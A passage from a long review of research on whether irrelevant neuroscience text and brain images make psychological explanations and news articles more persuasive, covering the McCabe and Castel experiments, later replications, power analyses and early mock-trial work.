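Social-science phenomena would make a better test, because the next science down is psychology and neuroscience is two steps down. Irrelevant psychology should raise ratings more if readers want the next science down, while irrelevant neuroscience should raise them more if the brain is special. The 2018 study tested a related prediction, that people would be especially drawn to neuroscience methods for social questions, and found that they were not. This counts against an indiscriminate fascination with the brain, although choosing a method from a list is a different task from judging a finished explanation.

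Wilson and colleagues failed to reproduce the general reductive effect. This result matters more because several teams have reproduced the effect of neuroscience on psychological explanations. If both patterns hold up, a general preference for reductive explanations can't be the main cause of the text effect. It then seems more likely that the text persuades because people see the brain as the proper explanation of the mind.

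### A feeling of knowing the mechanism

Neuroscience language may persuade readers by making them feel that they understand how something happens. *Explaining the alluring influence of neuroscience information on scientific reasoning* (Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, 2014) tested this with mock news articles about flawed psychological studies. Some versions included irrelevant neuroscience, and the others were matched for length. The researchers measured readers' sense of understanding separately from their ratings of the article's quality, and accounted for their reasoning skills, thinking dispositions and prior beliefs about the claim.

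Readers of the neuroscience versions thought they better understood the mechanism behind the behaviour. The neuroscience had a smaller effect on how they rated the article. The Neurocritic's *The Smouldering Glances of Neuroscience Information* (2014) called the result an "illusion of explanatory depth", psychologists' term for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand things. For example, people may feel they understand a bicycle until someone asks how its parts fit together.

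A circular explanation leaves out the cause. A sentence about the frontal lobe gives only a location, but it seems to supply the missing cause because it names a physical thing that was active at the time. An undergraduate in Weisberg and colleagues' choice study complained that a mention of the frontal lobe "just states where the processing is occurring". Readers who don't notice this may feel they have learned why something happens.

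Weisberg and colleagues found a hint that neuroscience persuades more when it is worded as a cause. One of their four explanations said that the parietal lobe "governed" babies' expectations in an arithmetic task, and the neuroscience reliably raised its ratings. In the item on the attentional blink, a brief lapse in noticing things, the frontal lobe appeared in a sentence separate from the explanation. The neuroscience had no reliable effect on that item in either of the two studies that measured it, and some participants said they couldn't see the connection. Causal wording can't be essential, though, because Fernandez-Duque and colleagues always put the neuroscience in a separate sentence and still found effects as large as 0.88 points.

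If Rhodes and her co-authors are right, quality ratings can understate the problem. Readers might rate an article nearly the same with or without the neuroscience, but feel much more confident that they know how the behaviour works. That extra confidence was almost certainly misplaced, because the added information was irrelevant. However, the researchers measured how well readers felt they understood the behaviour and did not test their understanding.

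Another theory is that brain mechanisms seem especially informative because people may be intuitive dualists, who half-believe that the mind is separate from the brain and so are surprised that thoughts have a physical basis. Weisberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people imagined a machine that could copy a person cell for cell. They usually said the copy would have the person's scars, but were less sure about memories and emotions. Headlines may rely on the same surprise. In Penn's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, Hopkins points to the thousands of search results for claims that meditation or marriage "literally changes your brain", and notes that everything we do changes the brain in some way.

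If dualism explains the appeal of neuroscience, people who separate mind from brain should be more easily impressed by it. In three of their experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked students about dualist beliefs, such as whether they had a soul separate from the body, and found no correlation between these beliefs and the appeal of neuroscience. The result also fits poorly with their own theory, which implies that people who say the brain runs the mind should be the most impressed by sentences about the brain. A questionnaire may be a poor measure of dualism, since someone can reject it when asked and still think like a dualist.

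### When readers already have an opinion

Most of these experiments used phenomena that few people have strong feelings about. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, used the death penalty and abortion instead. They expected participants to show motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that supports their views and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

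In the first experiment, 150 people read a newspaper article about a fictitious study in which researchers showed violent offenders a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement, and then scanned their brains. In one version, activity in the prefrontal cortex differed between the two groups, and the lead researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime. In the other, activity didn't differ, and he concluded that the death penalty does not deter crime. Participants then answered ten questions about the quality of the study and about neuroscience in general.

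Supporters of the death penalty rated the neuroscience more highly when it showed a deterrent effect, and opponents rated it more highly when it did not. The interaction between attitude and result was significant (p = 0.005) and accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. A second experiment, with 149 people, concerned whether brain scans showed that a fetus could feel pain. The pattern was the same, but the interaction was stronger and accounted for about 12% of that variation. Both analyses excluded people who were neutral on the issue.

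Scurich and Shniderman concluded that neuroscience has only a "selective" allure, and that people treat it like any other evidence. The first conclusion does not follow because, as Weisberg and colleagues replied in 2015, every version of the articles contained neuroscience, so there was nothing to compare it with. Readers on both sides might have rated all the studies higher because of the brain scans and still preferred the ones that agreed with them. Testing this would have required matching articles with behavioural evidence instead.

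The experiments do show that a brain scan does not make people set their opinions aside, which weakens some of the larger fears about neuroscience in public debate. Holding on to an opinion in this way isn't necessarily irrational. Someone with good reasons to think that the death penalty doesn't deter crime should be somewhat suspicious of a study that finds it does, whatever the method. Prior belief also can't explain the text effect on findings about memory or attention, since few readers have opinions about those findings to defend.

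### Reasoning skill and expertise

To test whether careful thinkers are less persuaded by an irrelevant sentence, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave their students problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. They also asked the students to judge arguments whose conclusions followed logically but were plainly false, or were plainly true but did not follow.

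Students who did better on these tasks were often better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but the neuroscience swayed them about as much as it swayed everyone else. Only one of the correlations between reasoning skill and the appeal of neuroscience clearly suggested that skill protects students, and it was weak (−0.24). This makes sense if the brain sentence raises an explanation's rating without making the argument harder to judge. A student can see that an explanation is circular, rate it lower for that, and still add half a point because it mentions the brain.

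The neuroscience experts in the 2008 study resisted the added neuroscience, but it is hard to say why. Neuroskeptic pointed out that they were older than the other groups, with an average age of 27 compared with 20, and may have differed from them in education, intelligence and beliefs. They also read only additions from their own field. A neuroscientist knows that almost any task activates some part of the frontal lobe, so reading that a particular task does so tells them nothing new. The same person might still be persuaded by an irrelevant sentence about gene expression.

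Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, extended the question of expertise from neuroscience to reductive explanations in general. For that broader question, it matters whether experts recognize only the empty phrases of one field or have learned to check what any sentence explains. The results from studies of neuroscience text are mixed. Students in a physiological psychology course, almost all of them psychology majors, responded to the neuroscience much as introductory students did, and so did the neuroscience class of 2008. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, the text effect faded among science graduates, which hints at a more general skill, but the study did not test the same specialists inside and outside their own fields.

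## The 2008 experiments with brain images

The experiments on text compared explanations that mentioned the brain with ones that did not. McCabe and Castel used articles that were all about brain activity and changed only the picture beside them. Their results therefore concern what a picture adds to text that already discusses the brain.

| Experiment | Students | Design | Alternative to the brain image | Reported effect size (*d*) |
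|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | Within-subjects | A bar graph, or no picture | 0.26 |
| 2 | 128 | Within-subjects | A map of activity across the scalp | 0.20 |
| 3 | 108 | Between-subjects | No picture | 0.40 |

McCabe and Castel described these effects as small to medium. Even for the largest effect, a randomly chosen reader who saw the brain image would give a higher rating than one who didn't only about 61% of the time. Other researchers drew stronger conclusions when they cited the work, including one paper, quoted by Michael and colleagues, that concluded "clearly people are too easily convinced".

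### Watching television and doing arithmetic

In the first experiment, every student read three articles of about 300 words, each on a made-up brain-imaging study. The titles were "Meditation Enhances Creative Thought", "Playing Video Games Benefits Attention" and "Watching TV is Related to Math Ability". Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and the researchers varied these pairings between students.

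The television article reported that watching TV and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching TV improves maths skills. This argument has two gaps. The temporal lobe helps with hearing, language and memory, so two tasks can both activate it without using the same mental process. Neuroscientists call this mistake reverse inference, because it works backwards from an active region to a mental process. Even if the two tasks did share a process, it wouldn't follow that watching TV makes anyone better at arithmetic. McCabe and Castel included errors like these to give readers some reason for doubt.

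The bar graph for this article had two bars of similar height, one for temporal lobe activity during each task. The brain image showed which areas were active. Students who saw neither had only the description in the text.

After each article the students rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree): that the article was well written, that the title described the results well, and that the scientific reasoning made sense. They rated the reasoning higher with the brain image than with the bar graph or with no picture. McCabe and Castel show these averages only in a graph, but one can estimate the differences from the statistics they print. The value they label "MSE" would normally measure random error, but here it seems to measure how far apart the averages are. On that reading, the difference between the brain image and no picture is

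$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.70}{156}} \approx 0.15$$

The estimate is probably sound, because the same formula gives the right answers for the writing question, for which the paper prints the averages. The difference between the brain image and the bar graph is also about 0.15 points, so the bar graph had practically no effect on how students judged the reasoning. The average would rise by 0.15 if about one student in seven moved up one step, say from "disagree" to "agree".

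The writing ratings followed a different pattern, averaging 2.77 with no picture, 2.90 with the bar graph and 2.92 with the brain image. Either picture made the article seem better written, but only the brain image made its reasoning seem better. This contrast is the best evidence in the experiment that brain images have an effect that other illustrations don't.

The picture had no effect on the title ratings, which averaged between 2.55 and 2.60 in all three conditions. This makes it less likely that students liked everything more when they saw a brain. The title "Meditation Enhances Creative Thought" also states a conclusion, so we might expect students convinced by the picture to rate it a better description of the results. Perhaps the picture made the argument seem more reasonable without changing what students thought the study had found.

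Because every student saw all three formats, some may have noticed what was changing and adjusted their ratings in response. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (*Fooled By the Brain*, 2013) concluded that brain images may bias judgments only in certain contexts, and reading several formats in a row could be one of them.

### A brain image against a scalp map

Brain images are more colourful and complicated than bar graphs, and this alone might have impressed the students. In the second experiment, McCabe and Castel therefore compared a brain image with a topographical map, a circular plot in which bands of colour show activity across the scalp. The map was also visually complex, but they assumed that fewer people would recognise it as a picture of the brain. Each student read the television and video game articles, one with each kind of picture, and rated only the reasoning.

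The students rated the reasoning higher with the brain image, but the evidence was weak. The test statistic was t(127) = 1.85, so the average difference was 1.85 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation in that average. The usual two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, requires a statistic of about 1.98 for significance at the 5% level, and 1.85 gives a p-value of about 0.07.

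A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction and has a lower threshold, about 1.66, which this result exceeds. McCabe and Castel had a prediction, so one could defend a one-sided test, but they don't say they used one. Their second experiment did not find a significant effect by the two-sided standard of their first.

The experiment also had no condition without a picture, so it can't show whether the brain image made the reasoning seem better or an unfamiliar coloured circle made it seem worse.

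### A news story about lie detection

The third experiment came closest to ordinary reading. Each student read a version of a real BBC News article, *Can brain scans detect criminals?* (2005), with the bolder title "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". The article covered a claim by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania that the frontal lobe is more active when people lie. Half the students also saw a brain image showing activity in the frontal lobes. Independently of this, half read a final paragraph in which a researcher criticised the idea of using the method on real criminals.

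The students then rated how far they agreed that "brain imaging can be used as a lie detector", again from 1 to 4. Michael and colleagues, who obtained the raw data, report that agreement was 0.26 points higher with the picture. This is a raw difference, and it matches the standardised effect of 0.26 in the first experiment only by coincidence. The published test result implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.50, so the true effect could be half a point or almost nothing.

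As in the first experiment, the picture did not affect how well students thought the title summed up the results. The criticism lowered the average rating of the title from 2.41 to 2.07. The students had evidently absorbed the criticism, yet it did not reliably reduce their agreement that brain imaging could detect lies.

When Michael and colleagues reanalysed the data, the image effect was larger with the criticism (*d* = 0.56, p = 0.04) than without it (*d* = 0.31, p = 0.27), although one might expect criticism to weaken the picture's influence. The difference could easily be chance, because there were only about 27 students for each version of the article, and McCabe and Castel had found no sign that the effect of the picture depended on the criticism. Still, the version with criticism was probably closer to what the public read, since BBC News had also reported that other experts doubted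 the laboratory results would apply in real life.

The third experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the other two. It compared a picture with no picture, and each student saw only one version. It also produced the largest effect, so Michael and colleagues chose it for their ten replication attempts, in which the effect almost disappeared.

### Did the picture add information?

McCabe and Castel called their brain images, bar graphs and scalp maps "informationally equivalent" and considered the images redundant with the text. Critics have objected that the brain images contained extra information, at least in the article about television.

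The bar graph showed the total activity in the temporal lobe during each task. Two tasks could produce equal totals while using different parts of the lobe. The brain image showed active patches of similar shape in similar places, so readers could reasonably give it a somewhat higher rating. This also applies to the comparison with no picture, if the text mentioned only the temporal lobe as a whole.

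The extra information helps with the step from brain activity to a shared mental process, but it gives no reason to think that watching TV improves maths. A careful reader should still rate the reasoning as poor, though slightly higher than without this information. Ratings rose by only about 0.15 points, so the extra information could in principle account for the whole rise. We don't know whether it did, because nobody asked the students if they had noticed that the patches overlapped.

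The objection may not apply equally to the other articles. Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, a textbook lesson on the experiment, describes the bar graph for the video game article as showing more parietal lobe activity in expert gamers than in novices. (The lesson's labels may not be reliable, because it also places the activity in the television graph in the parietal lobe, while the original paper places it in the temporal lobe.) A picture of exactly where activity occurs adds little to an argument about how much there is, and a bar graph shows amounts more clearly. If students were responding to the extra information, the brain image should have helped the television article more than the video game article. McCabe and Castel reported only averages across the articles, so their results can't show whether it did.

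The objection still partly applies to the second experiment. A scalp map shows roughly where activity occurs, but software fills in the colours between widely spaced electrodes. The brain image was more precise, and that precision was relevant to the television article.

The third experiment is much harder to explain this way. The article already stated that the frontal lobe is more active when people lie, and an image of frontal activity mostly repeats the point. Whether brain imaging can serve as a lie detector depends on how often it would misclassify liars and honest people, especially outside the laboratory. The image offered no evidence about these errors, so if it raised agreement, it did so without giving readers a good reason to agree.

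The 2008 paper's evidence for undue persuasion therefore comes mainly from the third experiment. That evidence is limited, because the experiment used only 108 students and one article, and the interval barely excludes zero.

### Why a picture of the brain might persuade

McCabe and Castel thought that brain images persuade because they give an abstract mental process a visible, physical basis. They also speculated that text about the brain influences people's conscious judgement of an explanation, while images influence something less deliberate. They did not test either idea.

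They had a more practical explanation for their small effects. All their articles described brain research, and the students had presumably seen brain images in the press before. Both could have made the articles more credible in every condition, leaving less room for the picture to raise ratings. This is plausible, but it also implies that a brain image may add little when the text beside it is already about the brain, and most readers see brain images beside such text.

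If a visible physical basis is what matters, pictures that look more like a real brain should be more persuasive. Keehner, Mayberry and Fischer (2011), in *Different clues from different views*, compared five kinds of image from the neuroscience literature:

- a whole brain
- an "inflated" brain, with the folds smoothed out so that activity inside them is visible
- a cross-sectional slice
- a "glass" brain, which shows activity through a transparent outline
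- a topographic map like the one in the second experiment

First, 31 people without expertise rated the images for complexity and for qualities related to realism. Another 122 novices then read five fictitious neuroscience articles, each with a different image, and rated the scientific reasoning. They gave higher ratings to articles whose images the first group had judged more three-dimensional. The images' complexity was at most marginally related to the ratings.

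This might explain the second experiment of 2008 without any special appeal of the brain, because a topographic map is flat. But the finding is fragile. Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, point out that Keehner and colleagues examined four characteristics of the images: complexity, realism, three-dimensionality and familiarity. Only three-dimensionality had a significant effect, and it was significant only without a correction for the number of tests. If none of the four mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a chance of about 19% that at least one would pass the 5% threshold:

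$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

Realism, the characteristic that one would most expect to matter on McCabe and Castel's account, was among those with no significant effect.

Keehner and colleagues also had no condition without a brain image. Their results could suggest which of the five image formats makes an article seem most credible, but they can't show whether any of them makes it seem more credible than no image would. Michael and colleagues add that readers saw the five images in succession, and may have rated articles higher when their images were easier to take in than the others.

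## Later experiments that repeated the brain-image test

Michael and colleagues originally wanted to build on the 2008 finding. When they had trouble producing the basic effect, they searched the literature and found that nobody had published a successful replication. They then tested the lie-detection article from McCabe and Castel's third experiment ten more times, using the original materials.

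### Ten repeats of one news story

The 1,971 people in these experiments thought the research was about visual and verbal learning styles. Each person read the article on its own or next to the picture of frontal lobe activity, then rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that brain imaging could be used as a lie detector. The first five experiments used the article without criticism, and the last five used the version in which experts criticise the claim, because the picture had seemed to have a larger effect with that version in 2008.

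| Experiment | Readers | People | Mean without picture | Mean with picture | Raw effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical Turk | 197 | 2.90 | 2.86 | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| 2 | University students | 75 | 2.62 | 2.85 | 0.23 (−0.03 to 0.48) |
| 3 | High school students | 45 | 2.96 | 3.07 | 0.11 (−0.16 to 0.39) |
| 4 | Mechanical Turk | 368 | 2.93 | 2.89 | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) |
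| 5 | Psychology students | 529 | 2.86 | 2.91 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| 6 | Mechanical Turk, with criticism | 113 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.10 (−0.21 to 0.41) |
| 7 | General public, with criticism | 68 | 2.41 | 2.74 | 0.32 (0.00 to 0.64) |
| 8 | Mechanical Turk, with criticism | 191 | 2.73 | 2.68 | −0.06 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| 9 | Mechanical Turk, with criticism | 194 | 2.54 | 2.72 | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.37) |
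| 10 | Mechanical Turk, with criticism | 191 | 2.66 | 2.64 | −0.02 (−0.21 to 0.17) |

In four of the ten experiments, people agreed slightly less when they saw the picture. Only Experiment 7 was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.048). Someone who had run just that experiment would have reported a successful replication, with an even larger effect than the original 0.26. But even if the picture does nothing, at least one of ten experiments will pass the 5% threshold about 40% of the time. Experiment 5 had nearly eight times as many people as Experiment 7, and the difference there was 0.04.

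Michael and colleagues pooled their ten experiments with the 2008 data and found a raw effect of 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14 (p = 0.07). Average agreement would rise by this much if one reader in fourteen moved up one step on the scale. As with the text experiments, the pooled figure includes the original result, which raises it. The ten repeats alone, weighted by their precision, average about 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.09.

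The picture appeared slightly more persuasive in the three experiments on paper (3, 5 and 7) than in the online ones, but the results varied no more between experiments than chance could plausibly explain, so there is little reason to think that paper matters. Age and education made no difference to the effect. The online experiments excluded the 24% to 31% of participants who failed an attention check. Including them lowers the pooled estimate to 0.04.

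A hundred words of expert criticism seem to have changed agreement much more than the brain image did. Among the Mechanical Turk readers who saw no image, average agreement was about 2.92 without the criticism and 2.62 with it. These two groups were in separate experiments, so other differences between them might have contributed to the gap. In the 2008 data, the image had a larger effect on readers who also saw the criticism, but that pattern did not clearly return in the later experiments. The average image effect was about 0.02 without the criticism and 0.07 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

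### How many readers a small effect needs

An experiment's power is its chance of producing a significant result when there is a real effect to find. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the true raw effect and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. The standard deviation in most of the ten repeats was near 0.6, so detecting an effect of 0.07 would take

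$$n = 2 \times 7.84 \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.07}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}150$$

people in each group. The 2008 experiment had about 54. If the true effect was 0.07, an experiment of that size had only about a 9% chance of finding it.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 54 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.23 points to be significant. If the true effect is 0.07, the pooled estimate, a researcher who got a significant result would have overestimated it more than threefold without making any mistake. This may fully explain the 2008 result of 0.26. The difference between that result and the repeats' average of 0.04 is just short of significant (p ≈ 0.07), so the two sets of results may be consistent. The pooled estimate also lies inside the original confidence interval.

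Even combined, the ten repeats would have had only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07, so they cannot distinguish a tiny effect from none. They do rule out a large one, since the upper end of the pooled interval, 0.14, is about half the effect McCabe and Castel found. Michael and colleagues reasonably concluded that the picture had "little to no influence".

The text effect is several times larger than the image effect on a standardised scale. Divided by a standard deviation of 0.6, the pooled image effect is a *d* of about 0.12, compared with about 0.40 for the pooled text effect. Without the 2008 data, the figures are about 0.06 and 0.34. At these smaller sizes, a random reader who saw the picture would give a higher rating than one who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 60% for neuroscience text. An experiment on text would need only about 136 people per group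 for 80% power, so researchers can reproduce the text effect with samples far too small to reliably detect the image effect.

### Words and pictures in the same experiment

This comparison is not entirely fair, because participants in the text experiments rated how satisfying they found circular explanations, while those in the picture experiments said whether they agreed with a news story. These differences in question and material could explain part of the gap in results.

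Fernandez-Duque and colleagues avoided this problem in the first of their four experiments. Their 91 students read some explanations without irrelevant neuroscience text, some with it, and some with both the text and a brain image. Fernandez-Duque took the images from journal articles and matched them to the text. For example, one text said that the memory centres in the medial temporal lobe change with age, and its image had that region circled. The captions described the images accurately but added no information.

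Adding neuroscience text raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, and adding an image to the text raised them by a further 0.05 (p = 0.64). The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the image's effect of roughly −0.17 to 0.27. The upper end is less than a third of the text's effect in this experiment and well below the 0.48 that the researchers found for text after they reworded it. The same students rated the same kind of explanation in the same way, so a difference in what they were asked can't explain why the text had a larger effect than the image. The experiment shows that an image adds little to neuroscience text, but it doesn't show what an image would do alone, because no explanation had an image without the text.

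Soo-hyun Im and colleagues found more support for an effect of brain images when they tested popular articles about education. According to Medical Xpress (2018), readers found the articles more scientifically credible when they came with both a description of neuroscience findings and a colourful brain image. This remained true after the researchers controlled for readers' knowledge of neuroscience, familiarity with education and attitude to psychology.

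To isolate the picture's effect, we need to compare articles that had both the description and the picture with articles that had only the description. A significant difference between articles with both additions and articles with neither can't show how much the picture contributed, even though the description alone did not reliably raise credibility. One comparison can reach significance and another narrowly miss it when the two effects are nearly the same size.

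### Brain scans against other pictures

Some critics of brain imaging thought the pictures not only added credibility but also attracted attention and research money that the science didn't deserve. Hook and Farah therefore asked 988 people in three experiments to rate how credible and interesting the research was and whether taxpayers should fund it. They compared brain scans with stock photographs and, in two of the experiments, bar charts. Each person saw only one type of picture, with three different texts.

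The first experiment used invented research summaries of four or five sentences. One reported that obese people showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex when they looked at pictures of food, and concluded that they have more trouble resisting the urge to eat. For the other two experiments, Hook and Farah switched to real news stories about temptation, bullying and love for babies, because they thought a brain image might be more striking when it illustrated something emotional and personal.

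| Experiment | People | Scale | Credibility (scan / photo / chart) | Interest (scan / photo / chart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0–100 | 77.6 / 71.8 / 74.6 | 78.1 / 70.4 / 69.7 |
| 2 | 194 | 1–5 | 3.75 / 3.80 / not tested | 3.60 / 3.46 / not tested |
| 3 | 614 | 1–5 | 3.72 / 3.74 / 3.67 | 3.65 / 3.61 / 3.64 |

Brain scans did not reliably raise credibility in any of the experiments, but the first experiment is only weak evidence against an effect. Credibility was 5.8 points higher with scans than with photographs, about a third of a standard deviation, which is close to the size of the original effect. With around 60 people per group, the interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 12. The third experiment is much more informative because its interval excludes an effect as large as the one in 2008. The difference between scans and photographs was −0.02 points on a five-point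 scale, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.11.

Ratings of interest showed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, participants found summaries with brain scans clearly more interesting than the others, by about half a standard deviation. The advantage shrank to 0.14 points in the second experiment, which was not significant, and almost disappeared in the third. In the first experiment, scans also had a reliable advantage over bar charts in ratings of innovation and funding, but not over photographs, perhaps because people found the charts dull. In the third experiment, scans had no reliable advantage over either charts or photographs for funding.

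None of Hook and Farah's three experiments had a condition without a picture, so they could not detect an increase in credibility that was the same for every illustration. They were better suited to testing whether brain images make an article more credible than other pictures do, and the largest experiment counts against that claim. The texts also contained no errors of reasoning, unlike the 2008 television article, so the results can't rule out that a brain scan helps to hide a bad argument. The results do conflict with the original lie-detection experiment, which also used a real news story without obvious logical errors.

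Hook and Farah also tested whether dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the brain, are more impressed than other people by pictures of brain activity. They found no sign of this in any experiment. In the two larger experiments, dualists agreed less with the conclusions than physicalists did, whichever picture they saw.

In an earlier experiment, *Persuasive images in popular science* (2012), Gruber and Dickerson gave 183 undergraduates one of four versions of the same news article, including one with an artistic image and one with a science-fiction image. They found no significant differences in how the students evaluated the article. With about 46 students per version, the confidence interval around any standardised difference would extend roughly 0.4 in each direction. The experiment therefore could not have ruled out the effect of 0.40 from 2008, although Gruber and Dickerson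 were right that images do not seem to have a strong effect.

### When readers can compare

Schweitzer and colleagues ran five experiments. They found no effect of brain images in the first four, which included direct repeats of some of the 2008 work. They designed the fifth to favour the image as much as possible. People read two invented research summaries with faulty reasoning and little neuroscience language, one of which came with a realistic three-dimensional brain image. They rated the reasoning more highly when they saw the image.

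The effect depended on the order of the summaries. According to KNKX's commentary, people rated the second summary higher if it was the only one with the three-dimensional image. This effect was moderate (*d* = 0.5). When the summary with the image came first, people rated the two about the same (*d* = −0.02). *Reported 'neuroimage bias' not as strong as first believed* (Crum, 2014) quotes Schweitzer's conclusion that "neuroimages aren't particularly persuasive unless you have something to compare them to".

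Hafdahl (2016), in *Opposing Experts, Relative Judgments, and the Reemergence of the Neuroimage Bias*, likens this to a contrast effect, in which something seems more impressive next to a plainer alternative. Readers who see the brain image first have no plainer alternative to compare it with. Readers who had just rated a summary without an image may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment when they saw one.

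Comparison might explain the results of the first two experiments of 2008, because their students read several articles with different pictures. But it can't explain the lie-detection experiment, where the effect was largest even though each student saw only one version. A chance to compare also doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect, because the students of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues read 18 explanations with and without pictures, and the pictures barely affected their ratings. However, that experiment differed from Schweitzer's in several ways, including the neuroscience text that came with every picture. Schweitzer and colleagues also changed several things at once in their fifth experiment, so it is hard to say which changes mattered besides the order.

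An effect that requires a comparison would seldom matter to readers of science news. Crum reports that Schweitzer suggested it could matter more in court, where jurors hear from competing experts.

### Pictures and felt understanding

Almost all of these experiments measured whether a picture changed people's opinion of an article. *Neuroscientific information bias in metacomprehension* (Ikeda, Kitagami and colleagues, 2013) instead measured people's opinion of their own understanding. Participants estimated their understanding of a topic, read a text about brain-imaging findings on it, rated how well they had understood the text, and then took a comprehension test.

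In the first experiment, some participants read the text alone and others read it with brain images. Those who saw the images thought they had understood the text better, but they did no better on the test. The second experiment compared brain images with bar graphs. Participants again rated their understanding higher with the brain images, so the effect was not just a response to having an illustration.

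This study is the main exception to the run of null results, and its design is stronger than theirs in one respect. It doesn't depend on the picture being redundant, because any useful information in the images should have raised scores on the comprehension test. The test could still have missed something readers learned from the images, such as where some activity occurred. The lack of a difference in scores is also a null result, and if the test or the sample was small, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

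The result resembles what Rhodes and her co-authors found with irrelevant neuroscience text. It also does not contradict the findings of Michael and colleagues, because someone can feel they understood an article about lie detection very well and still doubt that brain scans can catch liars. Asking readers whether they agree with an article would therefore not reveal whether a picture made them overestimate how much they had learned.

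### Why the pictures did so little

If the 2008 effect was mostly chance, its disappearance in later experiments needs no further explanation. Even so, brain images add surprisingly little credibility, given that a sentence about the brain reliably makes explanations more satisfying.

Michael and colleagues suggest, much as McCabe and Castel had, that a picture adds little when the text is already about the brain. This fits the experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, in which the text had a large effect and the picture a negligible one. It also fits Schweitzer's fifth experiment, in which a picture had an effect beside a text with little neuroscience language. But it can't explain why McCabe and Castel found a larger effect than the replications did, since the replications used the same article. The texts in the study by Ikeda and colleagues were also about brain imaging, yet pictures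 still made readers feel they understood more. The suggestion is therefore, at best, plausible only for credibility. A direct test would vary the neuroscience language and the image independently, so that some readers get an irrelevant brain image with a text that doesn't mention the brain.

The repeats with neuroscience text count against a general loss of faith in neuroscience, but pictures might still have lost their novelty while the words kept their appeal. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* takes its title from that idea, and Schweitzer and colleagues wrote that the "persuasive punch of neuroimagery has dulled" as people have seen more of it. But Crum reports that Schweitzer and other colleagues looked for the effect in mock trials in 2009 and 2010, fully expecting to find it, and could not. The supposed decline would therefore have had to begin almost as soon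 as McCabe and Castel's paper was in print. Courtroom evidence is different from a news article, so the mock trials don't rule out a change in ordinary readers.

Michael and colleagues also suggest that most readers lack the knowledge to make use of a brain image. Pictures often help people understand a text by connecting it to things they already know, as a diagram of a bicycle pump does. People tend to treat information that comes to mind easily as more familiar and more likely to be true, so a helpful picture can also make a text more convincing. A reader who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are may get no more from a picture of them than from "an ink blot". If so, people who know a little neuroscience should be more easily swayed by brain images than people who know none. Michael and colleagues found that education made no difference, but general education is a poor measure of whether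 someone can read a brain scan.

The findings on felt understanding do not fit this account well, because a brain image that was no better than an ink blot should not make people feel that they have understood a text. Perhaps the image makes readers feel better informed without making any particular claim easier to believe. Researchers could check this by asking the same readers how well they understood an article and whether they agreed with it, then testing what they had learned.

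Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* criticises the whole debate for ignoring established theories of persuasion. According to those theories, a picture's effect should depend on whether it is central to the message and on whether readers are willing and able to think the message through. Superficial features should generally sway people most when they are not thinking hard. Mechanical Turk workers paid 30 to 50 cents to read an article about lie detection seem likely to read that way. Yet the picture had little effect on them, and the estimated effect fell when Michael and colleagues added back the people who had failed the attention check. This is only a rough test of careless reading, because some of those people may not have looked at the picture at all.

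The picture was also not central to the lie-detection article, so the ten repeats can't show whether pictures have more influence when they convey the main point.

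## Mock trials with brain scans as evidence

The experiments on articles and explanations asked people only for an opinion. Jurors decide what happens to someone, and they do so after the opposing side has had a chance to challenge the evidence. Researchers use mock trials to test whether brain scans sway people under these conditions. Participants read a summary of an invented case and give a verdict or a sentence.

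Lawyers were using brain scans long before anyone tested their effect. After John Hinckley tried to assassinate President Reagan in 1981, his lawyers presented a scan of his brain to support a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) cites an estimate that neuroscientific or genetic evidence was used in 5% of US murder trials and 25% of death penalty trials in 2012. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, notes that some parties have also offered scans as evidence that a person is honest or in pain.

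Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, judges weigh how much a piece of evidence helps establish a fact against the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury. *Brain Images as Legal Evidence* (2010) argued that jurors could learn very little about criminal responsibility from brain images and might be misled by them, and proposed experiments to test whether the images do mislead jurors.

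To isolate the effect of the picture, a mock-trial experiment needs two versions of the case with the same neuroscience testimony. In one version, an expert only describes the defendant's brain scan, and in the other, the expert also shows it.

### Intent, insanity and the death penalty

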